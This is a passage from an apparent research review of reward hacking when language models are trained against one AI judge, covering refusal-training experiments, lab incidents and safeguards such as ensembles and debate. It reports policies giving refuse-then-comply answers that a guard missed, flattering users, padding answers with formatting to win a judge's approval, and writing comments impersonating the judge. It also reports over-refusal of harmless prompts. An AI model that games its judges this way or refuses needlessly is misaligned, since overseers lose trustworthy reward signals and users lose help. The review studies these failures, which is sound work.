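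Training reduced the harmful answers that Jev missed, but more slowly than those it caught, so the share it missed rose. Taken alone, that rise might suggest that the policy was learning to exploit Jev. The higher share still matters if the developer also uses Jev to filter the finished model's answers, because the filter would catch a smaller fraction of the remaining harmful ones.

### More missed harm under a pass/fail reward

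The table shows missed harm in the main Llama runs during the first 50 steps and the second half of training.

| Reward | Seed | According to Qwen3Guard | According to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Probability | 2 | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Probability with helpfulness | 1 | 1.25% → 0.47% | 0.45% → 0.41% |
| Probability with helpfulness | 2 | 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.84% → 0.45% |
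| Pass/fail | 1 | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Pass/fail | 2 | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| Probability with delegation | 1 | 1.58% → 2.59% | 1.03% → 1.11% |
| Probability with delegation | 2 | 1.65% → 2.27% | 0.92% → 1.19% |
| Second judge only | 1 | 1.67% → 2.71% | 1.03% → 1.17% |
| Second judge only | 2 | 2.17% → 2.60% | 1.41% → 1.29% |
| WildGuard | 1 | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
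| WildGuard | 2 | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

The pass/fail reward used the same judge as the probability reward, yet missed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Both increases were significant. Attack success on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, still fell from 28.7% before training to 16.3% and 16.7%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have approved the reward.

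Researchers currently use pass/fail rewards. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a policy with a reward of one if a single judge classifies the final reply as safe and zero otherwise. The Qwen Team's guard-only reward had the same form.

The two rewards that used GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdicts also increased missed harm on Llama, but not significantly. On Qwen, missed harm fell in all four runs with those rewards, so yes/no verdicts do not always increase it. There was no pass/fail run on Qwen, so it is unclear whether Jev's verdicts would have increased missed harm there.

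In a later, unplanned analysis, Lee and colleagues split the prompts by subject. Under the pass/fail reward, missed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts. It rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest, which was not significant. The early part of each run included fewer than 60 harmful health prompts, and gpt-oss-120b's judgments showed no significant change on them.

Model judges may also be less reliable on health. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges recognise explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If health advice is similar, Jev may have missed real harm on these prompts, or Qwen3Guard may have flagged harmless answers.

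### Comparison with the theory of pass/fail rewards

The formulas in the mathematical results section seem to predict the opposite. In the worked example, a pass/fail score limited the growth of harmful hybrids, while a finer score let them take over. The following attempt to reconcile theory and experiment is an inference, not a result that Lee and colleagues report.

In the worked example, the judge gave hybrids a higher score than clean refusals. Jev may instead score many of its misses below clean refusals. Suppose a group contains seven clean refusals with an estimated harm of 1% and one confident miss with an estimate of 6%. The rewards are therefore 0.99 and 0.94. GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, so each refusal gets an advantage of +0.35 and the miss gets −2.47, as strong a penalty as if the judge had rejected it outright. The finer score would thus discourage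 a harmful answer that the judge passes, whereas a pass/fail reward would give all eight answers a reward of 1 and provide no training signal.

The training records fit this explanation. On Llama, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups under the pass/fail reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Lee and colleagues also note that when pass/fail rewards did differ, they differed by much more. This larger difference probably matters less, because GRPO's division removes most of it.

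A lack of signal explains why missed harm would not fall, but it does not explain why missed harm rose. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that GRPO with pass/fail rewards settles at a higher probability of passing than the starting policy had. If all passing answers became more common by the same factor, missed harm would increase by that factor too.

The observed increase looks too large for that alone to explain it. Early in the first pass/fail run, Qwen3Guard rated 17.1% of answers harmful, including the 2.4% that were confident misses. If the other 14.7% had disappeared and all remaining answers had increased in proportion, confident misses would have risen to 2.8%. They actually reached 3.9%, even though most of the other harmful answers remained.

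On a prompt where most of the passing answers are misses, proportional growth would multiply the misses much more than an average over many prompts suggests. The KL penalty was also very small, and without an effective penalty, a pass/fail reward does not keep the mix of passing answers stable. Training could then drift towards misses even though the reward neither encourages nor discourages this.

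An intermediate grade might help. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) proves that, when scores are normally distributed, pass/fail verdicts hide some changes in a judge's underlying scores that a third grade would reveal. Cole recommends rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 when the judge can distinguish answers that partly meet a criterion from those that fully meet it. But finer grades cannot reveal a change that raises all the scores just as real improvement would. Lee and colleagues compared only the two extremes, so it remains unclear how many grades refusal training needs.

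### Answers that refuse and then comply

With WildGuard as the training judge, the two reference judges gave different results. According to Qwen3Guard, missed harm stayed near 0.2%. According to gpt-oss-120b, it rose in both runs, and in one the rise was significant, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Each step had about 102 answers to harmful prompts, so this is a rise from roughly one missed harmful answer per step to two.

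Most of the answers behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. WildGuard tended to misjudge such answers in Feng and colleagues' tests. They are also the closest that refusal training has come to reproducing the hybrids in the worked example. The policy's score on StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, also rose, from 0.018 before training to 0.046 and 0.031, but attack success on HarmBench fell to 4.0% and 6.3%.

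Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 late answers of this kind "unsafe", which is surprising because adding a refusal changed few of its verdicts in the fixed test. Some of the difference may arise because Feng and colleagues ran it in a strict mode, whereas Lee and colleagues counted "controversial" answers as safe. The policy may also have learned to produce answers that are harder to judge than ones with an added refusal, or gpt-oss-120b may have misjudged many of the 310. No person checked these answers, so the run suggests but does not firmly establish that the policy exploited the flaw.

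The result limits what the 11 runs with falling missed harm can show, because all of them used Jev. Another judge with the same form of reward may have produced the opposite trend, so a developer cannot assume that probability rewards are safe with every guard.

Other researchers have trained against WildGuard and concluded that the policy did not hack it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to rewrite prompts as attacks and to answer them, using WildGuard's yes/no labels as the reward. For Qwen2.5 7B, attack success on HarmBench's adversarial prompts fell from 27.8% to 16.1%, and the model still answered about 95% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

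They gave three reasons to think these gains were real. A policy trained with Qwen3Guard did slightly better on most of the safety tests, including those that WildGuard scored. Attack success also fell when other classifiers graded the answers, and failures fell on benchmarks with their own labels. This is good evidence that the policies had not simply adapted to WildGuard's quirks.

These measurements are weaker evidence about missed harm because they are overall rates. Under the pass/fail reward in Lee and colleagues' experiment, overall attack success fell while missed harm rose. The reward also gave the policy separate credit on harmful prompts for answers labelled harmless and for answers labelled refusals. In Feng and colleagues' tests, when an added refusal made WildGuard call a harmful answer harmless, WildGuard also called the answer a refusal 62% of the time. A harmful answer with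 an added refusal could therefore receive both credits.

### Attack success, over-refusal and helpfulness

Lee and colleagues tested the finished policies on public benchmarks. HarmBench's classifier measured attack success. Qwen3Guard counted refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. To measure helpfulness, gpt-oss-120b compared each policy's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with the untrained policy's answers, so a score of 50% means no change. Each table cell gives the results for the two seeds.

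| Policy | Reward | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Preferred to untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama | Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama | Pass/fail | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Llama | Probability with delegation | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
| Llama | Second judge only | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |
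| Llama | Probability with helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Llama | WildGuard | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
| Qwen | Before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen | Probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen | Probability with delegation | 6.0%, 23.7% | 74.3%, 17.7% | 13.3%, 20.0% |
| Qwen | Second judge only | 17.0%, 19.7% | 19.2%, 15.5% | 17.8%, 25.6% |
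| Qwen | Probability with helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

The probability reward greatly reduced attack success but made the policies less helpful. Llama's answers to ordinary instructions shrank from an average of 444 tokens to 183 and 283. The reward for those prompts depended only on whether the policy refused, so a short answer was enough. With the helpfulness term, Llama's answers were still shorter than before training, but gpt-oss-120b slightly preferred them to the originals.

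The refusal penalty did not reliably prevent over-refusal. Qwen refused 18% of the harmless prompts before training and 48% and 77% after training with the probability reward. Llama refused fewer than before. On XSTest, whose harmless questions are easier to recognise as harmless, Qwen's refusals rose less, from 8% to 10% and 21%. A developer could therefore reduce missed harm but get many more needless refusals. Lee and colleagues leave over-refusal on borderline prompts as an open problem.

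Results often differ as much between the two seeds as between rewards. They also changed greatly within single runs. One Llama run with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge had an attack success rate of 73% after 100 steps, 2% after 200 and 8% after 300, so which reward looks best can depend on when training stops. Both policies are small, and training updated only a small number of added parameters, so the benchmark results and the trends in missed harm may not hold for larger models.

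### What people made of the missed answers

All the figures for missed harm depend on the reference judges' verdicts. To check these verdicts, two annotators labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Both runs used the probability reward and a larger KL penalty than the main runs.

The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Eight of these (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%) were harmful according to the final human label. Of the 18 with the stricter "unsafe" label, which Lee and colleagues used to measure missed harm, two were harmful. Counting Qwen3Guard's flags as harmful answers therefore overstated confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

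In the second half of these two runs, missed harm as measured by Qwen3Guard was just over 1%. Dividing by nine to correct this figure gives about 0.12%, or roughly one answer in 850. This estimate is very rough because the correction is based on two harmful answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found errors in the same direction. It compared safety judges with more than 6,000 human labels on answers to adversarial prompts and concluded that the judges often overestimated how well attacks worked. However, people labelled only answers that one judge had flagged, so the study cannot show how many harmful answers that judge missed.

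The human labels in Lee and colleagues' audit are uncertain too. The annotators gave the same label to about 85% of the answers they both judged. But because most answers were clearly harmless, two people labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 81%. Their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.21, well below the 0.50 for harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. When they disagreed, the final label followed one annotator chosen to settle disagreements.

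No confident miss was labelled harmful by both annotators. If one annotator's label is enough to count an answer as harmful, the harmful share of the 60 flagged answers rises from 13.3% to 33.3%. Qwen3Guard would still have overstated missed harm threefold. Some of the content the judge "missed" may therefore be content that reasonable people disagree about.

The uncertainty affects the pass/fail result most, because nobody audited those runs. If only one in nine of the additional misses was harmful, the true increase was about 0.2 points instead of 1.5 or 1.7. Qwen3Guard might also have produced more false alarms as the policy's style changed, in which case there may have been no increase. This is less likely because gpt-oss-120b also measured a rise in both runs, though a smaller one, but the two reference judges can make the same errors.

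### Sending doubtful answers to a second judge

In the delegation runs, GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, received only the answers on which Jev was not confident, so harmful answers that Jev confidently passed never reached it. A higher confidence threshold would send more of these to GPT-4o-mini. In the test before training, raising the threshold from 93% to 99% cut the misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but meant delegating 63% of all responses.

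Delegation worked better on the answers that did reach the second judge. The audit included 40 answers on which Jev was unsure, nine of them harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. These false rejections may explain why Llama refused many more harmless prompts after training with delegation. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, caught eight of the harmful answers and flagged 26% of the harmless ones.

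Lee and colleagues then gave the second judges the answers that delegation would have skipped. Among the answers that Jev had confidently passed, ten were harmful according to the annotators' final labels. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same answer in both cases. Ten answers with disputed labels are too few to measure how good these judges are, but the result gives little reason to expect that a more capable model would find such cases with the same instructions.

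Strong judges did better in mathematics. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), one model checked another's solutions without the answer key. On hard problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong solutions, while two stronger models accepted 5% to 9%. A strong model can often check a solution by solving the problem itself, but it can't use that method to check whether a partly cautious reply about medication gives too much help.

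The same experiments show why the checker's verdicts are a poor way to monitor such a system. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the cheaper model on corrections of the solutions the checker had rejected. The combined system's error rate stayed near 3% when measured by the checker, but varied between 14% and 32% when measured by the answer key. This comes from a single run, but the gap is far larger than chance is likely to produce.

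Refusal training has no answer key, so people have to check the answers themselves, and checking a random sample would waste most of their work. Lee and colleagues estimate that only about one in 1,000 answers was harmful when both Jev and Qwen3Guard considered them safe, compared with about one in eight when Jev confidently passed them but Qwen3Guard flagged them. A second judge can therefore help people decide which answers to read, even if most of its flags are wrong. It will not find every miss, since both judges had called two of the ten harmful answers in the audit safe.

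## Reports from laboratories and single training runs

The refusal experiments in the last two sections mostly used small models trained for research. Laboratories train much larger models for public release and sometimes publish an account when training goes wrong. These accounts describe real training at full scale, but they rarely include a second run in which only the judge differs, so the claim that the judge caused the problem is usually an inference.

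### Stock reassurance in Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is an early report of overoptimisation in safety training. The researchers trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to handle harmful requests without any human labels for harm. A language model compared two answers to a harmful prompt and estimated which one better followed a written principle. The researchers trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these judgements and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its score as the reward.

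With too much training, policies responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurance to most of their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and explained the harm that racism does. It then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, and they tried four remedies:

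- They reworded some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation.
- They drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison instead of always using the same one.
- They trained the preference model on the first model's probabilities ("soft labels") instead of on zeros and ones.
- When that model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so they clamped them to between 40% and 60%. A range of 20% to 80% helped less.

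Clamping may work by shrinking the gaps between scores, though Bai and colleagues do not offer this explanation. In the usual kind of preference model, the score gap that best fits a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for 99% and 0.4 for 60%. With a KL penalty, the model drifts less when the gaps are smaller. The advantage of soft labels also fits Lee and colleagues' later finding that missed harm rose when the reward was pass/fail and fell when it was a probability.

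The judge is a plausible cause, because the habits appeared with longer training and seemed to weaken when the judge's training labels changed. But Bai and colleagues assessed the remedies by reading answers, without counting the phrases. They also do not report whether the preference model scored the same answers higher with the reassurance than without it.

Human labels caused a related problem. Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two answers, and models trained on those choices often gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new evaluation, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer an explanation when both answers were equally harmless. Under these instructions, models trained with the older method received lower harmlessness ratings late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the older method's preference model had learned to reward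 evasion.

### Selected answers in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used best-of-N selection to train a released model. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both on human comparisons. It fine-tuned the largest policy, which had 70 billion parameters, on answers selected from that policy's own outputs. The smaller policies were fine-tuned on the same answers, so any bias in the reward models could reach them too. Meta added reinforcement learning only for the last version.

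The third version was trained only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhymes. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which solved the problem, though the paper gives no figures. Since Meta changed the pool of answers and not the reward model, the narrow pool was probably the larger cause.

Meta also used the safety reward model to select training answers. It placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before adversarial prompts, then trained the policy to give the resulting answers without the instruction. When the original answer was already good, the instruction sometimes made the new one vague and full of generic concerns. Meta therefore kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. This works only if the reward model does not overrate vague caution.

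During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55% of unsafe responses. The tags reduced the effect of the missed responses, but an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could still earn the full helpfulness reward if it scored at least 0.15 for safety.

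Meta also varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. The reward model's average helpfulness score stayed constant even as needless refusals, measured with a separate classifier, increased. These refusals remained very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous. This comparison identifies the amount of safety data as a cause of over-refusal, but provides little evidence about the judge's effect because Meta did not vary the judge.

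Testers found that some intermediate versions of a model Meta was preparing for release called a topic inappropriate and then supplied the harmful content, like the hybrid answers in the worked example. Meta reports that the latest versions no longer did this. It is unknown whether the safety reward model had favoured such answers.

Meta looked for overoptimisation by scoring answers with a second reward model, trained on a range of public data, and saw no divergence. The main reward models had also learned partly from public data, so the check was not fully independent. Meta suggests that its regular updates helped. It collected human comparisons every week and gathered new ones on the latest policy's answers before each round of training. This resembles repeatedly replacing the judge, a practice whose benefit Gao and colleagues estimated, but Meta did not compare it with keeping one judge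 throughout.

### One judge for filtering and rewarding

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes using the same reward model to filter fine-tuning data and then to supply rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave a reasoning model its written safety policy along with each prompt and collected the model's reasoning and answers. The reward model, which had access to the safety policy, filtered these examples. OpenAI then fine-tuned the policy model on the examples that passed, with the safety policy removed from the prompts.

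An error by this judge can therefore affect training twice. How much that matters depends on the filter, as the invented numbers from the worked example illustrate. Suppose the filter removes plain compliance and keeps everything else. Reinforcement learning at β = 0.02 then ends with 28.9% harmful answers, the same as without the filter, because the ratio of hybrids to clean refusals has not changed. If the filter instead keeps the best of four answers, hybrids make up 7.8% of the answers before reinforcement learning starts, and the final harmful share is 51%. (This assumes that fine-tuning reproduces the selected mix exactly and that the KL penalty is measured from the fine-tuned model.)

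OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless prompts. The method evidently did not cause widespread refusal. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety data, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect.

OpenAI kept a filter of this kind for GPT-5's safe-completion training. The controlled comparison by Yuan and colleagues changed the whole safety-training method, so it does not isolate the filter's effect either.

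A developer could measure how much selection by the judge distorts a model by fine-tuning one copy on answers the judge chose and another on answers people chose from the same pool. Meta's paper and these two OpenAI accounts report no such test, so the effect of selection alone on their models is unknown, even though selection shaped the safety data for all of them.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

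In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes made at once, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than a language-model judge's verdicts. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

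OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the account does not isolate the effect of any of them, so the episode is weak evidence about training against a single judge. It does suggest that adding a reward can make a policy worse by weakening the influence of a better reward.

OpenAI's failure to notice the problem is more directly relevant. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had started to use as a reward, so they were poorly suited to detecting the update's bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

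### A habit traced to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) identifies much more precisely what caused ChatGPT to use the word "goblin" more often, mostly in metaphors. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose further with later models. OpenAI found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

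The instructions for that personality called for playful language, which could explain part of the difference, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples of them in the model's fine-tuning data. Stock refusals could spread in the same way if a developer reused a policy's answers to train the next model.

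This is the best-supported diagnosis among the laboratory accounts, because OpenAI checked directly what the reward favoured. It has since removed that reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. In its account, OpenAI reports no matched run without the reward and does not say whether a language model, a trained reward model or something else produced the score.

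### A sudden rise from 5% to 95%

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an academic project with 16 GRPO runs, which combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on questions from the HotpotQA dataset. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the correct one and gave a reward of one or zero.

After about 400 steps, GPT-4o began accepting many more of the policy's answers to SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions. Its acceptance rate rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. Su then examined the answers that the policy gave at the end of training to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of these answers, but 85% of the ones it accepted did not contain the correct answer. Of all 150 answers, 6.7% contained the correct answer, compared with 8.0% before training.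 The post does not explain why acceptance was so much lower in this sample than at the peak.

GPT-4o's acceptance rate was stable, varying by less than one percentage point on average when Su ran the judge five times on the same answers. The policy had started to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. To test whether this format misled the judge, Su had a model reformat answers without changing their content, then resubmitted them to GPT-4o.

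| Policy | Questions | Accepted before | After reformatting by GPT-4o | After reformatting by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's scores in all four tests, which is good evidence that the judge favours structured answers. The table does not fully support Su's conclusion that the trained policy's high scores came entirely from its formatting. Even after reformatting, the untrained model's answers scored well below the trained policy's, so the policy had probably learned something else that raised its scores. The reformatting models might also have added correct facts, and Su does not report checking the reformatted answers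 for them.

Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt and saw no reward hacking in many further runs. The new prompt may have helped, but 15 of the original 16 runs had shown no hacking with the old one, and Su does not report repeating the remaining run with only the prompt changed.

### A prompt that matched the judge's vocabulary

Optimisation against a judge can go wrong even when no model is trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model reviewed contracts and other documents, and another repeatedly rewrote the reviewer's instructions and kept the versions that scored well. In one of these systems, a judge compared the reviewer's explanation of each problem with a human's.

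The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimiser rewrote the reviewer's instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the reviewer's precision at finding problems did not change.

A person can read a change to written instructions, so it is easier to diagnose than a change to a model's weights. Wahi could see the added vocabulary and concluded that the whole gain was camouflage. But Wahi also reported that the judge had failed a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase, so some of the new passes may have been good explanations that the judge had wrongly rejected before. Precision at finding problems does not measure the quality of the explanations, so it cannot settle this.

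The result also comes from single runs on small sets of cases. The rates of 23.1% and 80.0% are consistent with 3 of 13 cases and 12 of 15, so they may not cover the same cases.

In another of Wahi's examples, a software error had reversed some of the correct labels. The judge applied the labels as given, so it marked the reviewer wrong for noticing that a contract lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the reviewer's instructions, which made the system worse at its task.

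### Rates and causes

Su's experiment is the only one of these cases with a known number of uneventful runs, and even there the failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Four of the 16 runs used only a mathematics reward, with no language-model judge. One of the other 12 failed, a rate of 8%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 38%. If only the four runs that relied entirely on the HotpotQA judge are counted, the rate is one in four, with a wider interval.

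Laboratories do not publish comparable counts of these failures. They report the ones that someone noticed, and goblins and flattery in a model's output are easy to notice. A policy that needlessly refused one narrow kind of medical question, or occasionally included a dangerous detail in a cautious answer, might never prompt an investigation. Published cases therefore show that these failures happen in real training, but they cannot be used to estimate how often. Finding the cause of a failure usually requires repeating the run with only the suspected reward changed, and none of these accounts includes such a repeat.

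## Comparisons of a single judge with several judges, debate and other safeguards

Researchers have tested how much of the harm comes from relying on one judge by keeping the training task the same and changing the judging method. Most studied summaries, mathematics or programming, so their results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

A judge can make mistakes that other judges do not, share a blind spot with them, or become unreliable as the policy's answers drift away from those the judge was trained on. The table shows which of these errors each safeguard mainly addresses.

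| Safeguard | Error it mainly addresses | Main cost | Evidence from refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several judges | Independent mistakes | Extra scoring of every answer | Only delegation to a second judge |
| Debate | Mistakes the judge can see once a critic points them out | Longer training and a critic that may mislead the judge | None in these studies |
| Critic trained with the policy | Blind spots and drift | A second model and a reliable checker | None in these studies |
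| Penalising or discarding flagged answers | Tricks that a monitor can recognise | False alarms | None in these studies |
| Early stopping | Drift | Trusted labels | None in these studies |
| Retraining the judge | Drift | New labels in every round | Meta's practice, without a comparison run |
| Comparing answers in pairs | Inconsistent scores | Stronger rewards for trivial differences | One method, alongside other changes |

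### Groups of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* adds groups of judges to Gao and colleagues' design. The experimenters trained five reward models on the same gold-labelled comparisons. All five began as copies of one pretrained model (a model already trained on general text). They differed only in the random starting values of the part that outputs the score, and in the order of the training data. The experimenters combined the five scores in three ways:

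- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores

Suppose four judges score a hybrid answer 0.9 and a fifth scores it 0.2, while all five score a clean refusal 0.75. The hybrid wins on the mean, by 0.76 to 0.75. The refusal wins on the lowest score, by 0.75 to 0.2, and on the mean minus half the variance, by 0.75 to 0.72. If all five judges score the hybrid 0.9, it wins under all three rules.

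In some runs, the experimenters reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With these noisy labels and best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, groups of judges reached a final gold score up to about 75% higher than the average for single judges. With clean labels, the improvement was about 30%. The gold score never fell with either of the two cautious rules, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

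In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to these rules prevented it without a noticeable loss in performance. A single judge needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also limited the real improvement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each model five times as a judge. This let them compare groups of judges built from the same pretrained model with groups built from different ones.

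The judges were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data. Yet two judges with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. In one best-of-N test, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the starting policy's. It preferred the selected summary 85.3% of the time when a single judge made the selection, 87.3% when a group of judges with the same pretraining did, and 90% when the judges in the group had different pretraining.

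Even in the more varied groups, the judges shared some errors. Policies trained for helpfulness against such a group wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the judges' training data. Summaries doubled in length. When the judges scored factual accuracy, policies wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of getting one wrong.

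Eisenstein and colleagues explain that judges tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake on answers far from their training data. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

A standard formula shows how much shared error limits the benefit of averaging. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has error variance

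σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges removes 40% of the error variance, and no number of judges can remove more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of judges grows, the trained policy converges on the one that is best for their average score, including any bias they share. Zhou's three-family panel and Yue and Vance's five-judge vote also kept many of the errors their members shared.

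Neither of the two ensemble studies trained a policy to refuse. In safety training, accepting an answer only if every judge approves it could reduce missed harm but increase false rejections. Suppose five judges err independently, and each misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Under this rule, the group would miss only one harmful answer in 100,000 but reject about 23% of good ones. Both effects would be smaller if the judges' errors overlapped, as Lee and colleagues found among guards.

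The cost of adding judges depends on the judge. Four more at Jev's price would add about $10 to one of Lee and colleagues' runs, while four more reasoning judges like those of Liu and colleagues would need another 128 graphics processors.

### Debate

Debate keeps a single judge but gives it an opposing argument to read. In the version that Kenton and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind, one model answers a mathematics problem as the solver, then argues as the critic that the answer is wrong. A weaker judge, which stays fixed throughout training, reads the answer and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.

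The solver's reward is the share r of votes that accept its answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training updates the model in both roles. Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model, so users never see the debate.

With the judge alone, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while with debate it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. Both setups used the same number of judges, so a developer may be able to avoid some of the harm without adding a judge.

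The policy trained without a critic learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with debate did not develop these tricks, though it still took mathematical shortcuts.

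Debate training was also slower, because it used a quarter of the learning rate (the size of each update) and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the delay in reward hacking may have come from this slower training rather than the critic's arguments.

The critic also learned tricks for winning debates. In preliminary runs with no limit on its visible output, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. It did this even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, because its reward depended only on getting the answer rejected.

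A weaker judge benefited from a longer debate. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic then raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge achieved without a reply.

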